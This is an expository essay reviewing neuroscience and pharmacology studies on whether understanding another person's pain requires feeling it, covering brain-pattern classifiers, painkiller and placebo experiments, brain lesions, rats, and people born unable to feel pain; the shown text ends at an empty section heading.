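Even if felt and observed pain produced identical patterns of brain activity, those patterns might reflect only arousal or attention. This is a common risk of reverse inference, in which a mental state is inferred from activity in regions such as the insula and cingulate. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey of more than 3,500 imaging studies, across all kinds of task, in which these regions were among the most frequently active. *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* (Timmers, Park and colleagues, 2018) points out that a similar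 network responds when people empathise with unpleasant states other than pain.

The same brain region may also serve different functions depending on which other regions it is connected with. According to *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors*, the anterior insula is more closely connected with the midbrain during felt pain. During empathic pain, the insula and cingulate are more closely connected with part of the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people think about other minds.

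### How pattern analysis works

Pattern analysis uses the differences between voxels that averaging removes. A simple classifier gives each voxel a weight, multiplies the voxel's activity by it and adds up the results. With the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), felt pain in the example scores 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4, and seen pain scores 1 − 3 + 1 − 3 = −4. A uniform response of (2, 2, 2, 2) scores 0, so the classifier can separate three states that have the same average.

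A program sets the weights. It receives scans with labels, such as "painful" and "not painful" or the volunteer's rating of each pain, and adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels. With tens of thousands of voxels to weight, it can easily fit chance patterns in those particular scans. Researchers therefore train the program on some of the participants and test whether it predicts the labels correctly for the rest. They repeat this until every participant has been in the test group.

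To look for shared representations, researchers train the classifier on one condition and test it on the other. They might apply the weights that predict how much a burn hurts, unchanged, to scans of people looking at pictures of burns. If the scores rise with the severity of the pictured burns, the two conditions share at least part of a pattern. If they don't, that pattern does not generalize to observed pain, though another might.

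### Separate patterns for felt and seen pain

Krishnan and colleagues ran this test on 28 volunteers. In one session they heated a patch of skin on the forearm or foot to 46, 47 or 48°C. In another they showed the volunteers pictures of injured hands and feet, and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to themselves and rate how much pain they might feel. For felt pain, they used the Neurologic Pain Signature, a set of weights from earlier work. For seen pain, they trained a new set, the Vicarious Pain Signature.

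The researchers then checked whether each signature scored the highest level of pain above the lowest in each of the 28 volunteers. The signature for felt pain did so for heat in all 28, but for pictures in only 32%. The signature for seen pain did so for pictures in all 28 and for heat in 64%, which is not reliably better than chance in such a small sample. The most reliable weights for seen pain were largely in the amygdala and regions used for thinking about other minds, not in the insula and cingulate.

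Krishnan and colleagues also analysed the same scans in the conventional way and found the familiar overlap in the anterior insula and cingulate. The same data therefore produced both results, as in the example with four points. Within the overlapping parts of the two regions, the weights of the two signatures were negatively correlated (−0.31 in the insula and −0.41 in the cingulate).

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell which part of the body was in pain, and these distinguished upper from lower limb with 93% accuracy for both felt and seen pain. They relied on the brain's usual maps of the body for felt pain, including the one in the primary somatosensory cortex, but on other regions, mostly towards the front of the brain, for seen pain. Hands and feet look different, so some of the result for seen pain may have more to do with the pictures than with pain. It still counts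 against the idea that observers locate another's injury on their own sensory map.

In the study's signature for felt pain, some visual regions have negative weights, so any vivid picture lowers the score, and the scores for pictures did fall below zero. These negative weights could have cancelled out a shared response in the insula. Krishnan and colleagues addressed this by training new classifiers within the overlapping regions alone, and classifiers trained on one kind of pain again failed to predict the other. But the classifiers trained there on seen pain could barely predict seen pain itself (71% in the insula and 57% in the cingulate), so their failure to predict heat is not very informative.

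Krishnan and colleagues asked volunteers to rate how much an injury would hurt if it happened to them. They chose these instructions because earlier work suggested that they would increase the overlap with felt pain, which makes the separation more impressive. But a person can estimate this calmly, and accurate ratings from a volunteer who felt nothing would still have been good training data. The Vicarious Pain Signature may therefore track a judgement about pain more than any unpleasant feeling.

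In another sample of 15 people, who received shocks or looked at pictures of pain, the score on the signature for felt pain was higher for shocks than for pictures in every person. The score on the signature for seen pain was higher for pictures on average, but in only 73% of individuals, which could easily be chance in a group this small.

### Common patterns across pictures and faces

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, reached a different result with a much larger sample. They scanned 238 young adults whose only task was to look at pictures of limbs being hurt, faces in pain and harmless versions of both. The volunteers also saw upsetting scenes without pain, which let the researchers check whether a classifier had learned to detect pain or merely unpleasantness.

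The table gives the accuracies. In nearly all cases the classifier received two scans from the same person and had to pick the painful or unpleasant one, so guessing would score 50%. But the 86% for unpleasant scenes seems to come from a harder test in which the classifier labelled each scan separately.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on hurt limbs | Tested on faces in pain | Tested on unpleasant scenes |
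|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt limbs | 96% | 69% | 58% |
| Faces in pain | 78% | 88% | 61% |
| Unpleasant scenes | 70% | 61% | 86% |

The classifiers for hurt limbs and for faces in pain each did best on the kind of picture they were trained on, but also did better than chance on the other kind. The brain activity patterns for the two kinds of picture therefore partly overlap. Both classifiers did only slightly better than chance on unpleasant scenes. The middle part of the insula contributed to both, but a classifier that used only this region never exceeded 71% accuracy.

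Zhou and colleagues then trained a general classifier on limbs and faces together and applied it to scans of 33 other people who had felt painful heat. It identified the hotter of two heat levels in 82% to 94% of them, depending on the pair of levels. Krishnan and colleagues had looked for this carry-over from seen to felt pain and not found it.

It is less clear how much of the common pattern is specific to pain. The classifier trained on unpleasant scenes recognised hurt limbs 70% of the time, not far below the 78% of the classifier trained on faces in pain. The gap was also eight points for recognising faces. Much of what limbs and faces have in common may therefore be that both are unpleasant to look at. But the classifier trained on pain predicted how much heat hurt, while the one trained on unpleasant scenes did not, which is Zhou and colleagues' best evidence that they had found something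 closer to pain. They concede that the unpleasant scenes were more varied than the other pictures, which may have put the classifier trained on them at a disadvantage.

Zhou and colleagues' general pattern and the Vicarious Pain Signature both predict seen pain, but the correlation between them is only 0.04. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their larger sample and the different instructions may explain why only their pattern predicted felt pain. The two teams also trained their classifiers on different tasks. Krishnan and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish worse injuries from milder ones, while Zhou and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish a knife in a hand from a knife in a vegetable. Any response to a painful picture, including alarm, would have helped with the second task. More painful heat is probably more alarming too, so alarm could be another reason why Zhou and colleagues'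 pattern predicted felt pain.

Earlier pattern studies also found similar brain activity for felt and seen pain, but not all of it was specific to pain. Zhou and colleagues describe one study in which felt and seen pain produced similar patterns in the left anterior insula, but so did disgust and unfair treatment. In another, felt and seen pain shared a pattern in the right middle insula that differed from its response to unpleasant things that did not hurt. If both results hold, the front of the insula may respond to unpleasantness in general, and the middle to something closer to pain.

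### Asking which ingredients are shared

Tor Wager was an author of both the study that found separate patterns and the one that found common ones, so this is not a quarrel between two camps. With Singer, he was also one of Zaki and colleagues, who advised asking which ingredients of pain an observer shares. To find out, researchers would take a pattern that responds to both felt and seen pain and test it on many other experiences. Its responses would show what it tracks:

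- If it responds to heat, pressure and other physical pains, but to nothing painless, it tracks pain itself.
- If it also responds to the threat of pain, but not to disgusting pictures, it tracks the particular unpleasantness of pain.
- If it responds to disgusting pictures and to losing money, it tracks unpleasantness in general.
- If it responds even to maths problems and to winning money, it tracks arousal.

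Zhou and colleagues' unpleasant scenes were a step in this direction. Researchers could use the same method to test whether observers respond to another person's heartbreak as they do to a physical injury. Krishnan and colleagues compared the Vicarious Pain Signature with a pattern for romantic rejection and found almost no correlation (−0.03). However, the rejection pattern came from a study of people's own rejections, so the comparison does not show how people respond when they listen to a friend describe one.

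Zaki and colleagues also criticised the usual training method, and their criticism applies to the results of Krishnan and colleagues. A classifier trained only on burns will rely on whatever best separates a bad burn from a mild one, such as signals about heat on the skin. An observer has no heat on her skin but might still share the urge to make the pain stop. The classifier may not have used this urge because it was less useful for grading burns. Zaki and colleagues suggested training on felt and seen pain together and testing on new examples of both. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method was not the most sensitive way to find shared patterns. Their result is good evidence that seeing pain does not reproduce the whole pattern of feeling it, but weaker evidence that the two have nothing in common.

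### What scans cannot show about necessity

Even a perfect match between brain activity during felt and observed pain would not show that people need to feel another's pain to understand it. The observer might recognise the pain first and feel bad afterwards, as Zahavi thinks, and a scanner that takes a second or more per image is poorly suited to showing which came first. The activity might also accompany understanding without contributing to it. Riečanský and Lamm write that most of the evidence on sensory cortex is correlational, and that finding out what these responses do may require experiments that alter them.

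Krishnan and colleagues' finding of separate brain patterns for felt and observed pain counts against the claim that one must re-create a pain every time one understands it, but not against the claim that one must have felt pain at least once. Their volunteers had all felt pain long before the study, and may have needed that experience to learn how bad a crushed finger is. Their brains could now store what they learned in regions that respond little to heat.

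Most findings are also averages over a group. In Fallon and colleagues' analysis, 34 of the 39 studies of observed pain contributed to the cluster of activity in the left anterior insula, but only 23 contributed to the one in the cingulate. The other studies may have been too small to detect a response, or some of their volunteers may not have had one. Group averages cannot distinguish between these possibilities, which matters because a claim about what understanding requires has to hold for everyone who understands.

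More basically, these experiments rarely test understanding. Zhou and colleagues' volunteers looked at pictures, some of them of actors, and did not have to judge anything while they looked. Krishnan and colleagues' volunteers rated injuries they imagined suffering themselves. Neither study included a sufferer whose own report could show how well an observer had understood the pain. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* notes that acupuncturists have weaker responses to others' pain in the insula and cingulate, presumably because they could not do their work if every needle upset them. The scans alone cannot show whether acupuncturists are also worse at telling how much a needle hurts.

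Researchers can get closer to an answer by interfering with the observer's brain, as they also do when they give observers painkillers or placebos. *Role of medial prefrontal cortex and primary somatosensory cortex* describes an experiment on touch in which magnetic pulses inhibited the primary somatosensory cortex. People then did worse on a task that involved another person's emotional state, but only when touch conveyed the emotion. A different kind of stimulation had no such effect in another study of observed touch. A comparable test for pain would ask observers how much someone hurts, with and without the pulses, and compare their answers with the sufferer's own rating. If the pulses made observers less accurate, this would show that people normally rely on the region, but a person or some other kind of mind might still be able to reach the same judgement in a different way.

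## Experiments that alter the observer's own pain

Researchers can use painkillers and placebos to change an observer's own pain and see whether her response to other people's pain changes too. Suppose a mother has taken a painkiller for a headache when her son comes in with a grazed knee. The tablet should weaken her response to his pain if that response uses the machinery that produces her own pain, and leave it unchanged if the machinery is separate.

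Most of these experiments ask observers to rate how much the other person hurts and how unpleasant it was to watch. The first rating is an attribution of pain, and the second is closer to vicarious feeling. One can change without the other, since a mother might think her child's graze is as sore as ever but wince less at it. The unpleasantness rating doesn't isolate shared feeling, because an observer may also find a scene unpleasant if she is sorry for the sufferer or expects the next electric shock herself.

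### Placebo painkillers

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, gave students an inert pill to reduce their pain. A doctor told them it was an expensive and highly effective painkiller. The experimenters then gave the students shocks to the hand, secretly weakening them so that the pill seemed to work. A control group took no pill. In the scanner, each student received some shocks and saw signals that a woman sitting nearby was receiving others, along with a photograph of her face looking pained or neutral. She was in fact working for the experimenters and received no shocks. The students knew she had not taken the pill.

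The results fitted the idea of shared machinery. The 49 students who had taken the pill rated their own pain lower than the 53 who had not (Cohen's *d* = 0.79). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The pill group also gave lower ratings for the woman's pain (0.52) and for the unpleasantness of watching (0.44). Their left anterior insula and the middle part of their cingulate cortex responded less both to their own shocks and to hers.

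In a second experiment, 50 other students all took the fake painkiller. Half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the receptors that morphine and the body's own opioids act on, and the other half took another inert pill. Students who took naltrexone rated their own pain (0.62), the woman's pain (0.70) and the unpleasantness of watching (0.63) higher than the others did. Their ratings did not differ reliably from those of the first experiment's control group. The body's opioids therefore seem to have produced the relief the students got from the fake painkiller. But Rütgen and colleagues point out that naltrexone may have affected empathy only indirectly, by bringing back the students' own pain.

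The lower estimates of the woman's pain have a simpler explanation. A student who has just had a shock of the painful kind, and found that it hurt only moderately, can infer that the same kind of shock hurt the woman moderately too. This is the argument from analogy, and he can make it from memory without feeling anything at the time. He should allow for her having taken no painkiller, but he may not allow for it enough. The inference could also explain the unpleasantness ratings, since someone who thinks a shock is mild has less reason to be upset by it.

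The researchers also had to leave out students whose own pain the pill had not reduced, because without relief there was no effect that could carry over to how they responded to the woman. But the remaining students may have been unusually suggestible, and might also have been readier to give the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

### Acetaminophen

Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is a real painkiller, so researchers can test it without telling people whether they have taken it. In *A social analgesic?*, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) describe it as a drug that reduces both physical pain and empathy for other people's suffering. They base this claim on two of their earlier experiments, in which students drank either 1,000 mg of the drug or a placebo. An hour later, the students read about people who had, for instance, cut a finger or lost their father.

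In the first experiment, with 80 students, those on the drug gave lower estimates of physical pain and reported less distress of their own. In the second, with 114, those on the drug again reported less distress, and also less compassion, but their estimates of the pain in the stories were no lower. Across all the tests in both experiments, the drug lowered distress by 0.47 standard deviations and compassion by 0.45, but estimates of pain by only 0.23.

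In the second experiment, the students also heard blasts of noise and then imagined another student hearing them. Those on the drug found the noise less unpleasant (5.9 out of 10, compared with 6.5) and thought it would hurt the other student less. In a statistical analysis, how unpleasant they had found the noise accounted for their lower estimates of the other student's pain from it, but not for their responses to the stories. Mischkowski and colleagues took this as a sign that people simulate pain closely, using their experience of the same kind of stimulus. One would also expect this result if the students used the noise they had just heard as evidence of how bad it was.

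The drug may not act specifically on pain. In the 2019 paper, it reduced what people felt when they read about others' good fortune, but did not reliably change their judgements of those people's pleasure. A drug that dulls all emotional reactions would lower distress at someone else's cut finger even if the observer's pain system played no part. The 2019 paper and the second experiment also both had 114 participants, so they may have used the same people.

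A later test of acetaminophen, reported in the conference poster *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy* (Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues, 2025), did not find the effect. In this study, 127 people took the same dose or a sugar placebo and saw pictures of hands and feet in painful situations. Both kinds of rating were lower on average with the drug, but not reliably. In a further analysis, men on the drug estimated less pain than men on the placebo, while women showed no difference. Splitting a sample after the main comparison has failed often produces a chance result, and the earlier experiments had found that the drug affected pain estimates least.

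### Relief in one hand

The placebo pill and acetaminophen were both meant to relieve pain throughout the body, so neither could show whether an observer uses her own sense of the injured part. If someone sees a right hand being cut and represents the injury in the part of her brain that maps her right hand, numbing that hand should affect her response more than numbing her left. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in a preregistered study, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, recording their predictions and main analyses before collecting any data.

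The experimenters put an inert gel on each participant's right hand and described it as a powerful local anaesthetic. They put another gel on the left hand and said it was inactive. They kept the 45 people for whom the placebo worked. On a scale from 0 to 8, these people rated painful shocks 3.6 points higher than painless ones on the right hand and 5.3 points higher on the left. They then looked at pictures of hands having everyday accidents.

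Participants did not rate injuries to right hands as less painful or less unpleasant to see than injuries to left hands. They rated the other person's pain 5.42 points higher for painful pictures than for painless ones when the pictures showed right hands, and 5.38 points higher when they showed left hands. For unpleasantness, the differences were 3.80 and 3.67. The right-hand figures are very slightly higher, the opposite of what was predicted. The data were about 8 times as likely if there was no reduction as if there was one for the pain ratings, and 14 times as likely for unpleasantness. The somatosensory cortex also responded no less to pictures of right hands. The anterior insula responded more to them, perhaps because the right hand was every participant's dominant hand.

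This is fairly strong evidence that observers do not rely on the matching part of their own body to judge an injury, but it does not show whether they share how bad the injury feels. Hartmann and colleagues compared their participants with 38 people who had rated the same pictures earlier without any gel. The participants with the gel found painful pictures less unpleasant (4.1 versus 5.1), whichever hand was hurt, but their estimates of the pain were no lower. The gel might therefore have dulled their feelings about other people's injuries in general. But the earlier raters did the task online, were nearly seven years older on average and saw more pictures, any of which could have affected their ratings. Settling this would have required a control group in the main experiment.

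In Rütgen and colleagues' experiments, the placebo lowered students' estimates of pain from a kind of shock they had just felt themselves. Estimates did not change in Hartmann and colleagues' study, where people judged accidents they had not just suffered. This difference would be expected if the placebo changed estimates mainly by changing the evidence people had from their own experience. The acetaminophen results fit less neatly, since estimates of pain in the stories fell in one experiment but not in the other.

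### Naltrexone on its own

A placebo works through belief, and believing one has taken a painkiller might directly affect judgements of other people. Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to remove such beliefs. They gave people naltrexone in one session and an inert pill in another, at least a week apart, and told them that both pills were meant to improve the brain scans. Neither participants nor experimenters knew which pill was which. The team recruited 42 people but lost seven because the machine that delivered the shocks malfunctioned.

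Because naltrexone blocks the body's own painkillers, the team expected it to make the shocks hurt more and to increase empathy. Instead, participants on naltrexone rated their own pain lower (*d* = −0.43) and found it less unpleasant when the other person was shocked (−0.36). Their estimates of the other person's pain did not change reliably (−0.21). The drug also did not reliably change how soon cold water began to hurt or how long people could keep a hand in it, though the researchers think they may have run that test too soon after the pill.

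The table lists these results alongside those of the placebo experiments. A minus sign means the treatment lowered the rating. The effect sizes are only roughly comparable, because the 2015 experiments compared different people, while the later two compared the same people under two conditions.

| Comparison | Own pain | Estimate of the other's pain | Unpleasantness of watching |
|---|---|---|---|
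| Placebo painkiller against no pill (2015) | −0.79 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| Naltrexone against inert pill, after placebo painkiller (2015) | +0.62 | +0.70 | +0.63 |
| Treated hand against untreated hand (2021) | −1.42 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| Naltrexone against inert pill, no painkiller expected (2026) | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.36 |

Naltrexone raised ratings in 2015 and lowered them in 2026. Braunstein and colleagues explain that the drug fairly consistently reverses pain relief once something has activated the body's opioids. When nothing has, different studies have found that it increases pain, reduces it or has no effect. They argue that the important result is that people's own pain and their discomfort at the other's pain moved together. This is reasonable, but it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would have, because a shared increase and a shared decrease would both have counted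 in its favour. Anything else that led people to give lower ratings on naltrexone, such as drowsiness, could also have lowered both.

Braunstein and colleagues reply that general dulling would also have lowered estimates of the other person's pain. But they have not shown that the drug left those estimates unchanged. With 35 people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 and would have missed an effect half that size more than half the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on estimates runs from about −0.55 to +0.13, which includes both no effect and one as large as the effect on people's own pain. The direct test of whether the drug affected ratings of one's own pain more than estimates of the other's was also not significant (*P* = 0.077). So the result does not show that estimates are independent of the observer's pain. The effect on unpleasantness (*P*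 = 0.043, two-sided) would also not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons, which the researchers chose not to apply.

The brain scans showed no meaningful activity, probably because the scanner was out of sync with the task. In an exploratory mediation analysis, the change in people's own pain mediated the drug's effects on both empathy ratings. This analysis cannot show that the change in pain caused the changes in the empathy ratings, because the same people gave all the ratings in the same sessions, and a general tendency to choose lower numbers would have produced a similar pattern.

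Still, it is suggestive that estimates changed least when people had no reason to think they had taken a painkiller. Braunstein and colleagues note that in blind tests, psilocybin, MDMA and alcohol also changed what people feel for others but not how well they identify what others feel. They also acknowledge that the placebo studies they build on all come from their own laboratory in Vienna and need independent replication.

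### Damaged and silenced brain regions

Unlike drugs, which reach the whole brain, injuries can be confined to one part of it. Rütgen and colleagues mention that patients with damage to the anterior insula show reduced empathy for pain. In *Anterior insular cortex is necessary for empathetic pain perception*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2012) asked such patients to judge whether people in pictures were in pain. The patients were slower and less accurate than healthy people. Patients with damage to the anterior cingulate did not have these difficulties, although it is the other region where scans most often show overlap between felt and observed pain.

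Evidence from patients with brain damage comes closer than the drug studies to showing that a region people use for their own pain also helps them recognise pain in others. But damage confined to one such region is rare, so the patient groups are small and a few unusual patients can affect the result. The insula is also involved in attention, so a patient with insula damage might misjudge a picture because he didn't notice a knife in it, not because he felt too little. Zahavi raised a similar doubt about patients who can neither feel disgust nor recognise it.

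Researchers can intervene more precisely in rats. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, recorded from individual neurons and found some that fired both when a rat was in pain and when it watched another rat receive shocks. Human imaging is too coarse to show whether the same neurons do both. Most of these neurons did not respond to a tone that the rat had learned to fear, so they were not simply responding to danger. When the researchers temporarily silenced the anterior cingulate with a drug, rats froze less as they watched another rat being shocked. They still froze at the tone, so they had not lost the ability to freeze or to be afraid.

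The region therefore contributes to a rat's reaction to another rat's pain. But a rat may freeze because it takes the other's squeals as a sign of danger nearby, without judging that the other is in pain. This may be why silencing the cingulate changed the rats' behaviour while damage to it left patients' judgements intact. The difference could also be due to timing, since patients have had months or years to find other ways of doing the task, while the rats had no time to adapt.

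### How this bears on the four claims

If observers felt nothing and still judged another's pain correctly, that would be evidence against the claim that understanding always requires feeling. But none of these treatments removed the feeling altogether. Hartmann and colleagues' participants still rated painful pictures 4.1 out of 8 for unpleasantness, so they had plenty of feeling on which to base their judgments. The experiments do suggest, though not consistently, that feeling can decrease without a matching decrease in the estimate of the other person's pain. That counts against the idea that people judge the strength of another's pain directly from the strength of their own reaction.

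The experiments cannot test whether understanding another's pain requires having felt pain at least once, because every participant had. They do suggest how past pain might help. People seem to use a shock they have just felt as evidence about someone else's shock, though such evidence could also come from other sources.

In the acetaminophen experiments, people who took the drug reported less compassion as well as less distress, but their ratings do not show whether they would have done less to help.

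The claim about accuracy is harder to test this way than it looks, because the woman in Rütgen and colleagues' experiments received no shocks, so there was no true level of pain to compare with the students' estimates. But the students believed that her shocks were real and knew that she had taken no painkiller, so having taken a pill themselves was no good reason to lower their estimates of her pain. If their own relief did lower those estimates, it made their judgement worse. The mother with the headache tablet would judge her son's pain better by looking at his knee than by relying on how strongly she reacts to it.

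## People who cannot feel pain and people who feel it on sight

To test whether understanding pain requires having felt it at least once, researchers need people who never have, because a painkiller cannot erase past pain. The closest they can get is people with congenital insensitivity to pain, an extremely rare condition that *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (Schon, Parker and Woods, 2018) defines as the inability from birth to perceive pain. The Scientist's *Life without Pain* describes a boy with one form of it who hardly whimpered when he bit off part of his tongue and did not scream during injections. Doctors diagnosed the condition when X-rays showed a skull fracture that nobody had noticed.

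Suppose a boy like this grows up and sees a girl shut her finger in a car door. If attributing pain requires having felt it, he should be unable to tell that she is hurt, or at least how badly.

### Judging a pain one has never had

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) describes three kinds of task that the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues gave to patients who cannot feel pain. When the patients rated how painful various situations would be from verbal descriptions, they answered no differently from people who feel pain normally. They were also about as likely to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of painful events without seeing or hearing the victim react, they gave lower and more variable pain ratings than the other group and had weaker aversive reactions.

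The first two results are strong evidence against the idea that people must have felt pain to attribute it to others. The patients could have learned from other people which injuries hurt and what a face in pain looks like. Parents and doctors presumably tell a child who cannot feel pain about both more often than they tell other children, since the child's safety depends on it.

The clips are harder to interpret. Danziger's team suggests that the patients lack a bodily resonance with other people's injuries, which past pain shapes in everyone else. But past pain could also help by teaching people how much different injuries hurt. By the age of ten, most children have shut a finger in something and found out how hard a knock must be before it really hurts. The boy who cannot feel pain has not learned this. A description such as "she shut her finger in the car door" names a kind of injury,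 so he can recall what people say about it, but with a silent clip he has to work out for himself how bad the injury was. He might underestimate the pain because he knows less about injuries, even if other viewers do not use any feeling of their own to judge it.

Among the patients, but not in the comparison group, estimates of pain were also strongly related to scores for emotional empathy, for both faces and clips. Danziger's team concludes that patients may greatly underestimate others' pain unless they are empathic enough to make up for their own insensitivity. For the clips, the difference between the groups could also be statistical, because people who feel pain normally agreed more closely with one another, which left less variation for empathy to account for. That explanation works less well for the faces, where the two groups responded alike.

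It is also unclear how inaccurate the patients' ratings of the clips were. The ratings were lower than those of ordinary viewers, who might exaggerate the pain, and were not compared with reports from the people in the clips.

### The same brain regions without the pain

Danziger's team later scanned patients as they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) lists 13 patients and 13 people with normal sensitivity. The anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex responded in both groups. Danziger said in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* that the team had expected a huge difference.

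These are two of the regions where scans most often show overlap between felt and observed pain. If the patients had no pain of their own to re-create, activity there cannot simply be the observer's pain system running again. Danziger's team thinks the activity may instead reflect how upsetting the scene is.

In people with normal sensitivity, more activity in these regions went with more bodily arousal, but in the patients it did not. In the patients, but not the comparison group, empathy scores were related to activity in regions near the midline of the brain that people use to take another's perspective. According to *Walking a fine line*, these midline regions included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, and, for faces in pain, a rear part of the cingulate.

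The link with empathy is weak evidence because the groups were so small. With 13 people, a correlation must be above about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so any significant correlation will look strong. If the measured correlation were 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.87. Finding a correlation in one group but not the other also does not show that the groups differ. Even correlations of 0.6 and 0 would not be significantly different in groups this small.

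### Inference, or a different simulation

Theorists can take the patients as a case of inference replacing simulation. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that the patients first work out what the other person feels, and that this reasoning then activates the insula and cingulate. People born without a limb are a partial parallel. *Pain suffering and the self* (2024) cites research in which seeing an injury to the limb they lacked activated regions such as the anterior insula, although they had no bodily representation of that limb. The researchers concluded that these people understood the pain through inference rather than resonance. But someone born without a left hand may well have felt pain in her right one, so she is a much weaker test than someone who has never felt pain.

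Simulationists can reply that the patients have felt emotional pain. The boy may never have had a sore finger, but he has probably been left out of a game and may have lost a grandparent. Danziger suggests that patients relate the physical pain they see to their own emotional pain. This fits the division of pain into parts, since the boy could simulate the unpleasantness of the girl's injury without simulating its throb or location.

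The reply is plausible, but it greatly weakens the claim that understanding pain requires feeling it. The boy cannot learn from grief that a crushed finger hurts more than a paper cut. He needs general knowledge about injuries to decide how much unpleasantness to imagine, and once he has that knowledge, he can rate the girl's pain without imagining anything. The reply also requires only that one has felt something unpleasant, not pain itself. Almost everyone meets that requirement, so patients of this kind cannot test it.

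The scans cannot show which of these the patients do, because activity in the insula and cingulate is a poor sign of feeling. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, describe a patient who remained emotionally aware of pain despite extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides. The two studies by Danziger's team also support this. In the first, patients who had never felt pain reacted less aversively than other people to injuries without visible suffering, but in the second, their insula and cingulate responded much as other people's did.

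The patients' brains may also have developed differently because no pain signals ever reached them. If so, we can learn little from these patients about how most people understand pain. This matters less for the claim that understanding pain requires feeling it, since one unusual way of judging pain correctly is enough to show that the usual way is not the only one.

### How insensitive the patients are

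It matters more whether the patients have really never felt pain. *Is pain the price of empathy?* describes them as "largely deprived" of the common pains that outside stimuli cause, so they may still have had others, such as an occasional headache. Congenital insensitivity to pain also covers several conditions. McDermott, Weir and colleagues studied people with mutations that disable NaV1.7, a channel that nerve cells need to signal pain, and found that they lacked one class of pain-sensing nerve fibre. The boy who bit his tongue had mutations in a different gene, which left his skin without pain-sensing nerves. Staud, Price and colleagues (2010), in *Two Novel Mutations of SCN9A (Nav1.7) are Associated with Partial Congenital Insensitivity*, report cases in which the loss was only partial. Ramirez, Habib and colleagues, in *Null Mutation in SCN9A in which noxious stimuli can be detected*,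 describe people who can detect a harmful stimulus without its hurting. Somebody who feels a pinprick as sharp but not painful knows something about the sensory side of pain, whereas somebody without the nerves may not. With only 13 patients, researchers can hardly compare results by type of condition.

People who lose sensation as adults would make a useful comparison because they can remember pain. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) reports altered responses to others' pain after such injuries, but the change could be due to the participants' chronic pain, the broken connection between brain and body, or a weaker sense of their own bodily state. The study therefore does not show what losing the ability to feel pain does by itself.

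None of the tasks shows whether the patients grasp what pain is like. Ramirez and colleagues note that people who lack working NaV1.7 also have no sense of smell. These people can know entirely from what others say that rotten eggs stink, and that they stink more than old milk. They could know that a crushed finger is agony in the same way, and a rating scale would not distinguish this knowledge from that of someone who has felt pain.

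### When one's own reaction is the wrong guide

Most people have felt pain, but not from everything that hurts somebody else. In *How Do We Empathize with Someone Who Is Not Like Us?*, Lamm, Meltzoff and Decety invented patients and told volunteers that they had a rare neurological disease that made the touch of a cotton bud painful and an injection feel like a mere touch. Other patients supposedly had tinnitus and reacted normally. The volunteers saw photographs of hands being injected or touched, imagined what each patient felt, and sometimes rated the pain. At other times they saw the patient's face and judged whether its expression matched how the patient felt. The researchers analysed data from 23 people.

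Anyone who projected their own reaction onto the unusual patients would have been wrong almost every time. In the face task, the volunteers were wrong in 8.7% of trials with the painless injection and 2.7% with the painful touch, compared with 3% for injections and 0.6% for touch with the ordinary patients. People can therefore correctly attribute pain to someone else from a cause that has never hurt them.

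This is less impressive than it sounds. The volunteers had learned the rule beforehand, and a picture at the start of each block reminded them which kind of patient they were about to see, so they only had to remember that touch hurt the unusual patients and needles didn't. A simulationist can also explain the result, since the volunteers could have imagined the pain of a needle and attached it to the cotton bud. In the scanner, seeing the painful touch activated the insula and cingulate, much as seeing ordinary injections did. But Lamm and colleagues had asked the volunteers to imagine the pain vividly, so this activity may show only that they followed the instructions. When the same people instead checked pictures of this kind for oddities, such as a missing needle tip, seeing a needle produced no detectable activity in the regions linked to pain.

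The volunteers had the most difficulty with the painless injections, taking about 2.1 seconds to judge the face, compared with 1.6 seconds after an ordinary injection. They also found these injections more distressing than a harmless touch and rated them slightly more painful, although they knew that neither hurt. Brain regions used to suppress habitual responses were more active, and so were the insula and cingulate, even though there was no pain to share. The volunteers' own dislike of needles seems to have interfered with their judgement. A theory account can explain this as well as a simulation account can, because any well-practised association between needles and pain would be hard to override.

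One result favours bodily sharing. The part of the somatosensory cortex that responded to touch on the volunteers' own hands was more active for pain in ordinary patients than for pain in the unusual ones. But the ordinary patients' pain came from a needle and the unusual patients' pain from a cotton bud, so the needle itself may have caused the difference.

Lamm and colleagues suggest that people often find it easier to understand someone in a situation they have never been in themselves, such as breaking a bone, because they have no reaction of their own to overcome. That may be true when somebody has told the observer what the other person feels. But Danziger's patients, who had no painful memories to mislead them, still gave low pain ratings when the clips left out the victim's reaction.

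### Feeling it on sight

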